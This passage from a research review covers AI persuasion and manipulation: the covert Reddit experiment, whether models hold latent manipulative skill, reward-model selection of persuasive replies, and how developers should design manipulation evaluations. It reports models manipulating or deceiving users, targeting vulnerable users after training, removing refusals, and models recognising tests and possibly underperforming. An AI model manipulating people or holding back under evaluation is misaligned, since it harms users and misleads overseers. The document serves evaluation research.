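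A statement in the AI Incident Database pointed out that the false identities also misrepresented groups who had no part in the experiment. For example, people may more readily doubt rape survivors' stories once an AI has invented one to win an argument.

The oversight failed too. The university's ethics committee called the project exceptionally challenging and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. According to the moderators, the researchers then switched from the values-based arguments the committee had reviewed to personalised ones without consulting it again.

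The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. The moderators replied that publishing would encourage other researchers to do the same. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that the researchers also apologised.

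There are less harmful ways to study persuasion on such a forum. The moderators noted that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. This deceives nobody, but the people who wrote the original posts never get to respond to the model. Researchers could also recruit volunteers for a longer study, as in the week-long simulation of a romance scam, and ask them to accept in advance that some of what they see may be deceptive. The conversations would be closer to daily life, but the volunteers would be more suspicious than the users of r/ChangeMyView had reason to be.

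## What the comparisons show about latent manipulative skill

When a model starts to manipulate people as soon as someone tells it to, it is tempting to conclude that it knew how all along. Such an ability would be a latent skill, one that a model has but does not show under ordinary instructions. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The same model behaves differently when only its instructions change.
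2. A few lines of instructions cannot teach a model a skill.
3. The instructed model moves people further than it would have without the instructions.

If all of these premises are true, the model must already have had the skill and not been using it. The argument is stronger for persuasion in general than for manipulation, because experiments that use manipulative instructions often fail to support the third premise.

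### What a prompt can supply

Instructions change what models do. Gemini sent manipulative messages more than three times as often when instructed to, although Llama's accuracy hardly fell when it was told to fabricate.

It is hard to say whether a prompt can teach a model a skill. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so whatever the model does next has to draw on abilities it already has. But one of those abilities is learning from context, which Jones and Bergen list as one of three reasons a model may produce persuasive or deceptive text, alongside examples in its training text and rewards during later training. A prompt can supply part of a skill this way, so a model that manipulates people after being prompted must have had the abilities needed to use the prompt, but may not have already known how to manipulate people.

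Akbulut and colleagues named the tactics in the prompt that made Gemini more manipulative, so Gemini's compliance may show only that it can follow a list. The agent in the romance-scam simulation was also guided by an agenda based on real scammers' materials.

A prompt that states a goal and leaves the method open provides better evidence of latent skill. The selling assistants in the bookshop experiment chose their own strategies, so they must already have had some skill at selling. Sabour and colleagues found no benefit from adding a list of strategies, which would suggest that GPT-4o didn't need one, but their experiment was too small to be sure.

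Nor was the skill entirely unused before the instruction, since Gemini sometimes used manipulative tactics when it had only a hidden goal.

### Whether the instructions add influence

Only some instructions make a model more influential. Letting GPT-4o invent claims added about 7 points when it argued for conspiracy theories. Ordering a model to fabricate claims added nothing detectable on British political issues, and Gemini's manipulative tactics made no significant difference to nine of twelve outcomes. Telling a model to sell books had the largest effect, but that comparison doesn't separate manipulation from ordinary salesmanship.

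Even when an instruction to manipulate makes a model more persuasive, the cause may be extra information rather than manipulation. If each additional claim adds about 0.3 points, as the British experiments suggest, a manipulative prompt that led the model to make seven more claims would move people about 2 points further even if its tactics had no effect. Researchers could check this by counting the claims in both conditions, or by instructing the model to make the same number in each.

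A finding of no gain from an instruction to manipulate is also ambiguous. It is evidence against latent skill, meaning skill that an ordinary persuasion prompt doesn't bring out, but the model could still be highly skilled. It might already use every effective tactic it knows under the ordinary prompt, in which case the instruction would add nothing.

### Producing a tactic, choosing one and changing a belief

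Manipulating someone takes at least three abilities: producing a tactic, choosing one that will work on that person, and changing what the person believes. A model could have one without the others.

Models can almost certainly produce manipulative tactics on request. Gemini did so, and the models in the British experiments generally used the methods in their prompts. This does not show that they are skilled at manipulation, because a person can write a textbook appeal to guilt without being good at making people feel guilty.

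Choosing the right tactic is harder than simply lying. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, imagine a model playing a dishonest car dealer with two potential buyers. One knows only the car's mileage, and the other knows only its age. The dealer has to lie to each buyer about the fact that buyer doesn't know. A model that told both the same lie would be deceptive but not very good at it.

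Jones and Bergen describe an experiment by Hagendorff that tested related abilities with text puzzles. When GPT-4 could mislead a burglar about which room held a valuable object, it almost always did. When it had to allow for the burglar expecting a lie, it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning and prompts that encouraged cunning raised this to about 60%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do much better.

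In the British experiments, which tested models in real conversations, one of the eight prompts described all the persuasion methods and let the model use any or none. Models given this prompt were 0.92 points less persuasive than models simply told to use facts, and the 95% intervals for the two prompts did not overlap. A model that could reliably pick the best method for each person should have done at least as well with this prompt as with any single method, because it could always fall back on facts. The models apparently chose less effective methods too often.

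More information about the person helped only slightly. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalisation:

- They added the person's initial rating, and the reasons the person gave for it, to the model's prompt.
- They trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with those details and others such as age, gender and political party.
- They gave the same details to a second model that selected the persuading model's replies.

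On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Models that weren't given personal details could still adapt to what the person said in the chat, so the 0.43 points may not capture the full effect of adapting to the listener. Researchers could measure that effect by having a model pick a tactic for each participant, then using it on half of them and giving the other half a tactic picked for somebody else.

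Training can make a model more selective about whom it manipulates. In a study by Williams and colleagues that Jones and Bergen review, models learned from the feedback of simulated users, a few of whom rewarded manipulation. In a therapy task, the trained models manipulated vulnerable users 95% of the time and other users only 2% of the time, so they could evidently tell the two groups apart. Because they learned this by training on simulated users, the result is not evidence that a prompt would elicit the same behavior or that it would work on real people.

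The evidence that models can change beliefs is strong, but most of it comes from ordinary persuasion prompts, so this ability is hardly latent. Fluent attempts can also fail. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people in the US read texts on ten political issues, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. GPT-4 wrote some of the texts using a persuasive prompt and a profile of the reader, including their politics and a value that mattered to them. These texts changed attitudes no more than neutral ones did (0.055 against 0.056 on the study's scale). This result needs some caution because, in a follow-up analysis in the same paper, GPT-4's texts changed attitudes by 0.127 more than the neutral text among people with typical starting attitudes, which is hard to reconcile with those averages.

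### Imitating manipulators in human text

Models may have learned manipulative tactics by imitating people. Their training text includes novels, screenplays, biographies and news reports, which contain many examples of con artists and dishonest salesmen. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot as playing a role. The prompt works like the opening of a script that describes a character, and the model continues the dialogue as that character would probably speak.

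On this account, the model doesn't settle on a single character at the start. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a chatbot that plays twenty questions without ever choosing an object. If the player gives up and regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, many characters may fit the start of a conversation, and fewer fit as it continues. In their view, a deceptive chatbot is playing a deceptive character, and the underlying model has no aims of its own.

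A model can be playing a role and still have the skill that the role requires. A perfect imitation of a successful con artist would steal just as much money, and Shanahan and colleagues note that the victims would find little consolation in learning that the model had only been playing a part. But imitation might limit the skill. A model that copies manipulators from text may reproduce their tactics whether or not those tactics suit the person it is talking to. Fiction may be an especially poor source to learn from, because writers often make manipulation obvious enough for the reader to notice. Gemini sent many more manipulative messages without gaining much influence, which fits this explanation but would also fit a skilled model whose listeners were hard to influence any further.

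Studies of models' internal workings provide some support for the imitation explanation. Researchers can break a model's internal activity into features that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a feature that pushes a model towards harmful behaviour. The training documents that activated it most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters.

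In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful advice, which can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. This training strengthened features connected with manipulation, deception and role-play. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible for the bad behaviour, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training models on these human-written documents did not reliably make them behave badly, but training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Stories about villains may supply the content of the behaviour without being enough to produce it. The paper did not measure persuasion.

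A more direct test would give the same manipulative instructions to a model before and after post-training and measure how much each version influenced people. If the earlier version influenced people just as much, the skill would have to come from the text it had learned to predict. The test would be awkward to run because a model without post-training tends to continue a document instead of following instructions. Researchers would have to present the conversation to it as a script and check that both versions were attempting the same thing. No such test seems to have been published.

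The British experiments come fairly close to measuring latent skill at ordinary persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave several open models further training only in general conversation, using 100,000 example dialogues that were not about persuasion. Even a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 then shifted people's opinions by about 6 points, so much of its persuasive ability probably came from its original training text. It is unknown whether the same is true of manipulation.

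Post-training may also make the imitation less faithful. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models without post-training, and considered it unclear how well their account would apply to models with it. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared versions of models from three families and found that post-training made them worse at predicting people's responses in psychology experiments. This is a reason not to assume that today's chatbots simply reproduce human behaviour, although predicting those responses is very different from manipulating someone.

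### Larger models and different post-training

A prompt may bring out only part of what a model can do, and larger or differently trained models may be able to do more. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that had used very different amounts of computation in their initial training. The best-fitting line was

attitude change = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(training computation)

where a is a constant. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore went with another 1.59 points of attitude change (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among open models that had all received the same practice in conversation, the figure was 1.83. Among models with their developers' own post-training, it was only 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so larger models in this group were not reliably more persuasive. Each company post-trains its models differently, which may have hidden the effect of scale.

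Two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although both are thought to have used the same amount of computation. Based on the line above, matching that gain through scale alone would take about 160 times as much computation (10^(3.50/1.59) ≈ 159). The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are both probably considerably larger. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, but the newer version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

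Someone who had tested only the August version, however good the prompt, would have underestimated how persuasive a model of that size could be. The later post-training may have brought out an ability that was already there, or it may have taught the model something new, so this doesn't prove that the additional skill was latent in the August version.

### Selecting the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a method that comes closer to measuring unused ability, because it leaves the persuading model unchanged. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how much each person's attitude had changed. It learned to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuasive the next reply would be. In later experiments, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the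 highest predicted effect.

The benefit of this method depends on how much the replies differ from one another. If their effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 12 replies is on average 1.63σ better than a typical one. The reward model won't always identify the best reply. If its predictions have a correlation of r with the replies' real effects, then

expected gain ≈ 1.63 × r × σ

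Halving the variation between replies halves the gain. Choosing from 20 replies instead of 12 raises it by only about 15%.

Using a reward model to select their replies made two open Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one improved from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The Llama models wrote every reply themselves, so they were already capable of more persuasive replies than they usually gave. They could not pick out those replies, but the reward model had learned to do so from data on real people. This is better evidence of latent ability than anything in the experiments on manipulative instructions. However, it shows an ability to persuade, and the selected replies may not have been manipulative.

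Additional facts probably explain only part of the improvement. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points per claim would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This estimate is rough because the value of a claim varied between experiments, but the reward model was probably also selecting for something else, such as replies that answered the person's last objection.

Commercial models gained much less from selection. Their average gain was 0.63 points across two experiments, one of which found no improvement. These models may already have been giving nearly their best replies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest instead that the replies may have been too consistent, which would make σ small and leave the reward model little to choose from. In that case, more varied replies might have revealed more ability.

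The reward model also compared only replies written under the same prompt. If the prompt called for storytelling, the reward model could not pick a reply written under the facts prompt for someone who would have found facts more convincing. The researchers therefore consider their results a likely lower bound on what such selection can achieve.

Training a model to imitate persuasive text has had mixed results. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, persuasion rose by only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. Dalmiere and colleagues found a clearer benefit. They started with a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had already made less likely to refuse, and trained it on conspiracy websites to overcome its remaining refusals. Training it next on arguments from Anthropic's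 persuasion study raised average attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage of training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments made no detectable difference.

The two projects may disagree because they used different baselines. The British models already had persuasion prompts before the additional training, while Dalmiere and colleagues compared their persuasive model with one that had learned to write like a conspiracy website. Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment also can't show whether the model's persuasive ability came from the initial training text, because their starting model had already been through post-training.

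Combining several methods had the largest effect. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted which combinations would persuade best, and those combinations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition. Among people who initially disagreed with the model's position, the figures were 26.5 and 15.2. The researchers made each prediction without using data from the conversations it covered, so luck alone is unlikely to explain these results.

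### Whether prompted results are a lower bound

In persuasion experiments, the effect measured with one prompt is a lower bound on the largest effect the model could have. If a model moves people by 9 points with one prompt, the best combination of prompt, training and selection must move the same people by at least as much, apart from chance error. Refusals and half-hearted attempts make the prompted result fall further short of the maximum. However, the lower bound holds only under the conditions of the trial, since people outside it may give the model much less attention. Researchers who try many prompts and report the best one also need to test it again on new participants, because part of its lead is usually due to luck.

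The same reasoning does not apply to the instruction effect, because that effect is the difference between two results and better methods could improve both. Suppose a model moves people 9 points with an ordinary prompt and 11 with a manipulative one. With a reward model selecting the replies, the figures might become 13 and 13.5, because selection finds effective honest replies that the model had rarely given. They might instead become 10 and 16, because the model had been manipulating people clumsily and selection corrects its mistakes. The original 2-point difference is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for what manipulation could add.

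To estimate how much manipulation adds to a model's maximum persuasiveness, researchers would need to put equal effort into optimizing honest and unrestricted replies. They could train one reward model to select the most persuasive honest replies and another to select the most persuasive replies of any kind, then randomly assign participants to one or the other. None of the experiments described here did this.

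## Using instructed manipulation in dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation helps a developer decide, before releasing a model, whether someone could use it to cause serious harm and, if so, what safeguards it needs. To test for manipulation, the developer instructs the model to manipulate volunteers over something harmless, and uses the result to judge what a fraudster or propagandist could do with it.

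A model that only partly complies with instructions to manipulate is a nuisance for a psychologist studying persuasion, but it can lead a developer to make the wrong decision about a release.

### Why a weak test makes a model look safe

Under-elicitation means failing to bring out a model's full capability. A refusal, a vague prompt or a missing tool lowers the measured effect, but few things other than luck or a flawed measure can raise it above what the model can do. A careless evaluation therefore tends to make a model look safer than it is.

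GPT-5.2 is an extreme case. It mostly debunked the conspiracy theories it was told to promote, so the resulting fall in belief does not show that it is incapable of promoting them.

A model can also comply fully with its instructions and still be less persuasive than it could be. In the British experiments, a small Llama model shifted opinions by about 6 points with prompting alone, and by about 9 when a reward model chose among its replies. If its developer had set a limit of 8 points for release, the model would have passed a test that used only prompts. Anyone able to build a reward model could then have raised its effect above the limit.

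Tests of other dangerous abilities allow for this by giving the model many attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes hacking challenges that the model could attempt between 10 and 200 times, and a single success counted as a solution. If a model succeeds on only 2% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

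This scoring suits hacking, because an attacker can often keep trying until something works. It doesn't suit persuasion trials, because hearing one argument affects how a person responds to the next, so a trial measures the average result of one attempt per person. The nearest equivalent is to generate many replies and send the best one, but the developer first has to train something that can recognise it.

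A model may also refuse to manipulate, or make only a weak attempt, because it recognises the test. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's newest model is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier ones, with mixed evidence on how much this changes its behaviour. Manipulation trials may be easy to recognise, since few real businesses tell a chatbot to sell a supplement through guilt and fear.

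### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for severe risks from its most advanced models. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the new category as covering models so persuasive that they could change users' beliefs. Most of the chatbots in the persuasion trials can already change beliefs, but the company's threshold is much higher. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches it when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", enough that additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected. The company calls this threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

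Before first releasing a new frontier model, the company runs early tests and compares the results with an alert threshold. The threshold is meant to ensure that no model reaches the critical level unnoticed before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the threshold, the company studies it more closely. If the company finds that the model has reached the critical level, or cannot rule this out, it adds safeguards and prepares a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it judges that the model is still far from the critical level, it may instead move the alert threshold.

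A persuasion trial can't settle on its own whether a model has reached such a threshold, because the threshold concerns harm, and a trial measures slider ratings and small choices. A simple formula shows what is missing:

expected harm = people reached × additional share who act × harm to each of them

Suppose manipulation persuades an additional 2% of people to put money into a fraudulent fund, and each of them loses £5,000. The fraudsters gain 200 victims and £1 million if they reach 10,000 people, but 200,000 victims and £1 billion if they reach 10 million. The trial estimates only the 2%. The developer has to judge the number of people reached and the loss per victim by other means, because both depend on who would use the model and how those users would find their victims.

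### What the Gemini reports found

In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the manipulation threshold or come near the alert. The main evidence was a study of 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a model instructed to win them over to a position and given a list of optional manipulative tactics. The rest read flashcards with arguments for or against the position. Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, influenced people significantly more than the flashcards did on most measures, and the two models did not differ significantly.

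The comparison between the models is weak evidence that manipulation had not improved. The study had 421 participants in the chat condition. Even if that many people talked to each model, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in a yes-or-no outcome only if the true difference was about 10 percentage points:

2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 421) ≈ 0.097

The company did not publish the alert threshold as a number either, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the model was.

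The study also had no arm with ordinary persuasion, so it could not isolate the effect of the manipulative instructions. This omission matters less for this threshold than it would in a psychology experiment, because the company wants to know the model's total influence.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not its instructions called for them. The company said it would monitor this and look into ways of reducing it, but based its decision mainly on how much people had changed. Outside testers separately sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. This result is useful evidence about the model's safeguards, but it provides little evidence about how persuasive the model would be without them.

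Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about fifteen pages to manipulation, including an assessment against the company's manipulation threshold and independent testing. In a summary quoted by thezvi, the company says it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching its thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons information and evading human oversight. The summary does not list manipulation, so the company presumably considers the model further from that threshold than from the other three.

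xAI also tests for manipulation. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes manipulation, along with hacking and weapons of mass destruction, in an assessment of dual-use capabilities, meaning those with both legitimate and harmful uses.

### A design with three arms

A developer needs to know how persuasive the model is by default, whether it starts to manipulate people when it has an incentive but no instruction to do so, and how much influence it could have without any restraints. A single manipulative prompt can't answer all three questions, so the following design tests each in a separate arm.

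| Arm | Version of the model | Instructions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persuasion | The one the developer plans to release | Argue openly for one side | Baseline |
| Hidden goal | The one the developer plans to release | Steer people to the same side without saying so, with no tactics named | Propensity |
| Full manipulation | One without refusal training | Pursue the same hidden goal using any tactic, including invented evidence | Capability |

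The hidden-goal arm imitates a prompt that a fairly ordinary business might write, perhaps without thinking of it as manipulation. The most important result is how the model behaves, so the developer should count manipulative cues and check the model's claims as well as measure belief. The developer has to run this arm on the version it plans to release, because the arm partly tests the model's refusals and habits.

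The full-manipulation arm has to use a model that doesn't refuse, since determined attackers can often remove refusals. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused to argue for between 10% and 40% of the most clearly harmful topics, depending on the kind of harm. After further training on harmful examples, it almost never refused. Google DeepMind warns that anyone who obtains a model's parameters may be able to remove its safeguards. A developer can produce a model that doesn't refuse more easily than anyone else, by omitting the refusal training or reversing it.

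The two versions should differ only in their tendency to refuse. A model taken from partway through training, before it has learned to refuse, may not have learned to hold a good conversation either, in which case testing it would understate the capability. Evaluators can check for this easily by comparing the versions on a few harmless persuasion tasks that neither would refuse.

If the threshold is relative to a world without AI, the trial also needs a group that reads cards. Suppose a trial has 1,000 people per group, and the average shifts are 3 points for the cards, 9 for ordinary persuasion, 10 for the hidden goal and 13 for full manipulation. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is 1.96 × 25 × √(2/1,000), or about 2.2 points.

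| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full manipulation and cards | 10 | 7.8 to 12.2 |
| Full manipulation and ordinary persuasion | 4 | 1.8 to 6.2 |
| Hidden goal and ordinary persuasion | 1 | −1.2 to 3.2 |

Suppose the developer has set its limit at 15 points above the cards. The estimate is 10 and the upper end of the interval is 12.2, so the model passes when tested with prompts alone. Choosing the best replies made the open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive, and a similar gain would raise the upper end to 14.5, still under the limit. The most persuasive combinations in the British experiments had about 1.7 times the average effect. A gain of that size would raise the estimate to 17, and the model would fail. The result therefore depends on how much the developer allows for methods it did not try, which it can't determine from the trial.

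The 4-point difference between full manipulation and ordinary persuasion can't be attributed to the instructions alone, because the two arms also used different versions of the model. Running ordinary persuasion on the version without refusals would separate the two effects. If that arm moved people by 10 points, removing the refusals would account for 1 point of the difference and the manipulative instructions for the other 3.

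The developer should choose the manipulative prompt in a pilot, then test it on new people, running all the arms at the same time. It also needs to test more than one topic, because Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini's success in finance, health or public policy poorly predicted its success in the other two. None of the topics can be truly dangerous, so the developer needs a separate test with simulated listeners to find out whether the release version would argue for violence or terrorism.

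### Success or attempts

A developer could set its threshold by efficacy or by the cue rate. Google DeepMind relies mainly on efficacy because its framework is about the harm that results from a model's abilities. A threshold based on cues could flag a model that convinces nobody, or miss one that persuades with invented statistics. For example, Gemini 3 Pro produced more cues than its predecessor, which would have counted as greater danger under a cue threshold, but the efficacy study found no detectable gain in influence.

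The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act similarly bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. But researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to their participants, so when they test a model before release, they have to infer that harm from milder effects.

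One argument for measuring a model's attempts to persuade is that a developer can do so before release, on any subject, without exposing anyone to them. Trials with human participants can also miss the rare successes that concern Kowal and colleagues. If a model's case for joining a terrorist group persuaded one listener in 10,000, a trial with 421 people would almost certainly record no successes, yet 10 million such conversations would produce about 1,000 recruits.

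Cues did not reliably predict success in the Gemini experiments, so developers cannot yet use them as a substitute for human trials. Efficacy with the refusals removed is the better basis for a capability threshold, while developers can use the cue rate and the rate of attempts on dangerous topics to judge whether the release version needs better safeguards.

### Which baseline to use

Google DeepMind defines the additional harm from misuse relative to a baseline without generative AI. This makes sense for release decisions, because leaflets, advertisements and swindlers have always existed, and the developer is responsible for what its model adds to them. But the result depends heavily on what the baseline group sees. Akbulut and colleagues used information cards in all three subjects, but presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group. The health cards were unusually persuasive,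 which may be one reason Gemini looked so weak on health. A developer could unintentionally make its model look safer by writing more persuasive cards.

Human persuaders are a more natural comparison for fraud and political canvassing, where the model might replace a person. Choosing which persuaders to use is difficult, because models beat professional canvassers by more than they beat elite debaters. Comparing single conversations can also understate the danger. If a model is half as persuasive as a human fraudster but can talk to a thousand people at once, it will do far more damage. A comparison with humans should therefore include the cost of each person persuaded.

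Honest persuasion by the same model is the right baseline for measuring how much manipulation adds. Lawmakers need this difference, the instruction effect, to decide whether to restrict particular tactics, and developers need it to decide whether to train their models not to use them. But it would be a dangerous basis for a release threshold, because a model that moved people by 30 points both honestly and dishonestly would have an instruction effect of zero and still be very useful to a propagandist.

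Comparing each model with the one before it has a different flaw, because small improvements can add up undetected. Suppose every new model is 2 points more persuasive than the last on a scale from 0 to 100, and the developer tests each one on 421 people. Each comparison has only about a 21% chance of detecting the improvement. After five releases the model would be 10 points more persuasive, but most of the tests would have found no significant change. A fixed threshold guards against this if the developer doesn't keep raising it. Google DeepMind also considers what other companies' models can already do when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That is reasonable for any single release, but if every company does the same, models across the industry could gradually become more persuasive.

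### Whether prompting is enough

Most people who misuse a commercial model will do so through prompts. They can't retrain it, and few of them have tens of thousands of persuasive conversations to learn from, so testing with a good manipulative prompt matches what the most likely attacker would do. A developer also can't test every training method that might elicit more persuasion, because there is always another to try. Commercial models became only slightly more persuasive when a reward model chose their replies, so prompting may already bring out most of their persuasive ability.

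The case against relying on prompts is strongest for models whose parameters are public, since the open Llama models gained the most from a reward model. A developer can't take back published parameters when someone finds a better way to use them. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that outsiders may put significantly more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing them. It says its evaluations try to include the tools and additional computation that people are likely to combine with the model. But the only elicitation it described for manipulation in the Gemini 3 Pro report was a set of instructions.

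Using a reward model to choose among replies is a reasonable minimum even for closed models, because an attacker with an ordinary paid account could do it without access to the parameters. The attacker would need data to train the reward model, but a fraud operation collects such data every day by seeing which conversations end in a payment. For open models, the developer should also try further training on persuasive conversations.

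### Finding enough participants before release

Detecting a 2-point instruction effect takes about 2,450 people per arm. A release decision often needs fewer, because the developer only has to show that the model is below the limit. Let T be the limit and d the true effect. To have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is below T, with a 5% risk of clearing a model that is exactly at the limit, the developer needs

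n = 2 × (1.64 + 0.84)² × σ² / (T − d)² ≈ 12.3 × σ² / (T − d)²

people per arm. With a standard deviation of 25, a model whose true effect is 5 points below the limit takes about 310 people per arm. A model that is 1 point below takes about 7,700. Here T should already include the allowance for better elicitation, which brings the limit closer and raises the cost.

Even the larger number is affordable for a company that can train a frontier model. If each participant costs £5, two arms of 7,700 people each cost £77,000. Time is the harder constraint, because developers often have several candidate versions of a model and may change the final one shortly before release.

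Testing a late version of a model and then checking the final one for changes would help. Google DeepMind did this for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, running its full tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and a smaller set on the final one. It also considered early results from a laboratory trial in which novices had used Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models. A manipulation trial on the previous model could serve the same purpose if the developer also tests the new one for improvements. A developer could also save time by reusing an old card group but would lose the benefit of randomisation, so it should recruit at least a small new group to check that people still respond in the same way.

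The hidden-goal arm can be much smaller than the others if the developer mainly wants to measure its cue rate. About 50 independent messages per arm are enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the Gemini experiments (8.8% against 30.3%). Messages from the same conversation resemble one another, so 50 conversations would be a safer minimum. A developer short of time could put most of its participants into the card and full-manipulation groups, which decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

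### Whether manipulation is a severe risk

OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks in 2025, and there is a good case for doing so. Severe-risk frameworks deal with catastrophes such as biological attacks, in which one success could kill thousands of people. Manipulation usually does its damage gradually, which gives journalists, banks, regulators and victims time to respond. Persuasion is also a normal part of commerce and politics, and there is no clear size of effect at which it becomes an emergency. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's account of the British experiments, reported little evidence that anyone was using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. Someone who accepts all this can still want rules against fraud and covert political campaigns, but think they belong in consumer law and a company's terms of use.

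Google DeepMind accepts part of the argument but keeps its manipulation threshold. For models that reach it, the company recommends a level of protection against theft well below the strictest in its framework, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

The argument for keeping manipulation as a category is that it could cause harm at scale. Akbulut and colleagues note that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. A single system prompt can shape millions of conversations. The lack of known cases is only partly reassuring, because victims of successful manipulation have little to report. AISI also expects that the situation may change as the technology advances, and dropping the category would remove a reason to run the trials that could reveal such a change.

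The two sides may also have different dangers in mind. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its threshold as covering direct interactions between people and AI. Akbulut and colleagues likewise did not study models that write propaganda for people to spread, the manipulation of whole groups, or conversations by voice and video. A model could therefore stay below the threshold and still be very useful to someone running an influence campaign, so a passing result offers little reassurance to anyone worried mainly about elections.

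In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. It applied the tier to weapons of mass destruction and to models that might undermine human control, but not to manipulation. The measured effects of manipulation seem to fit such a tier well, because they are large enough to matter when millions of people use a model, but nobody has shown that they could cause a catastrophe.
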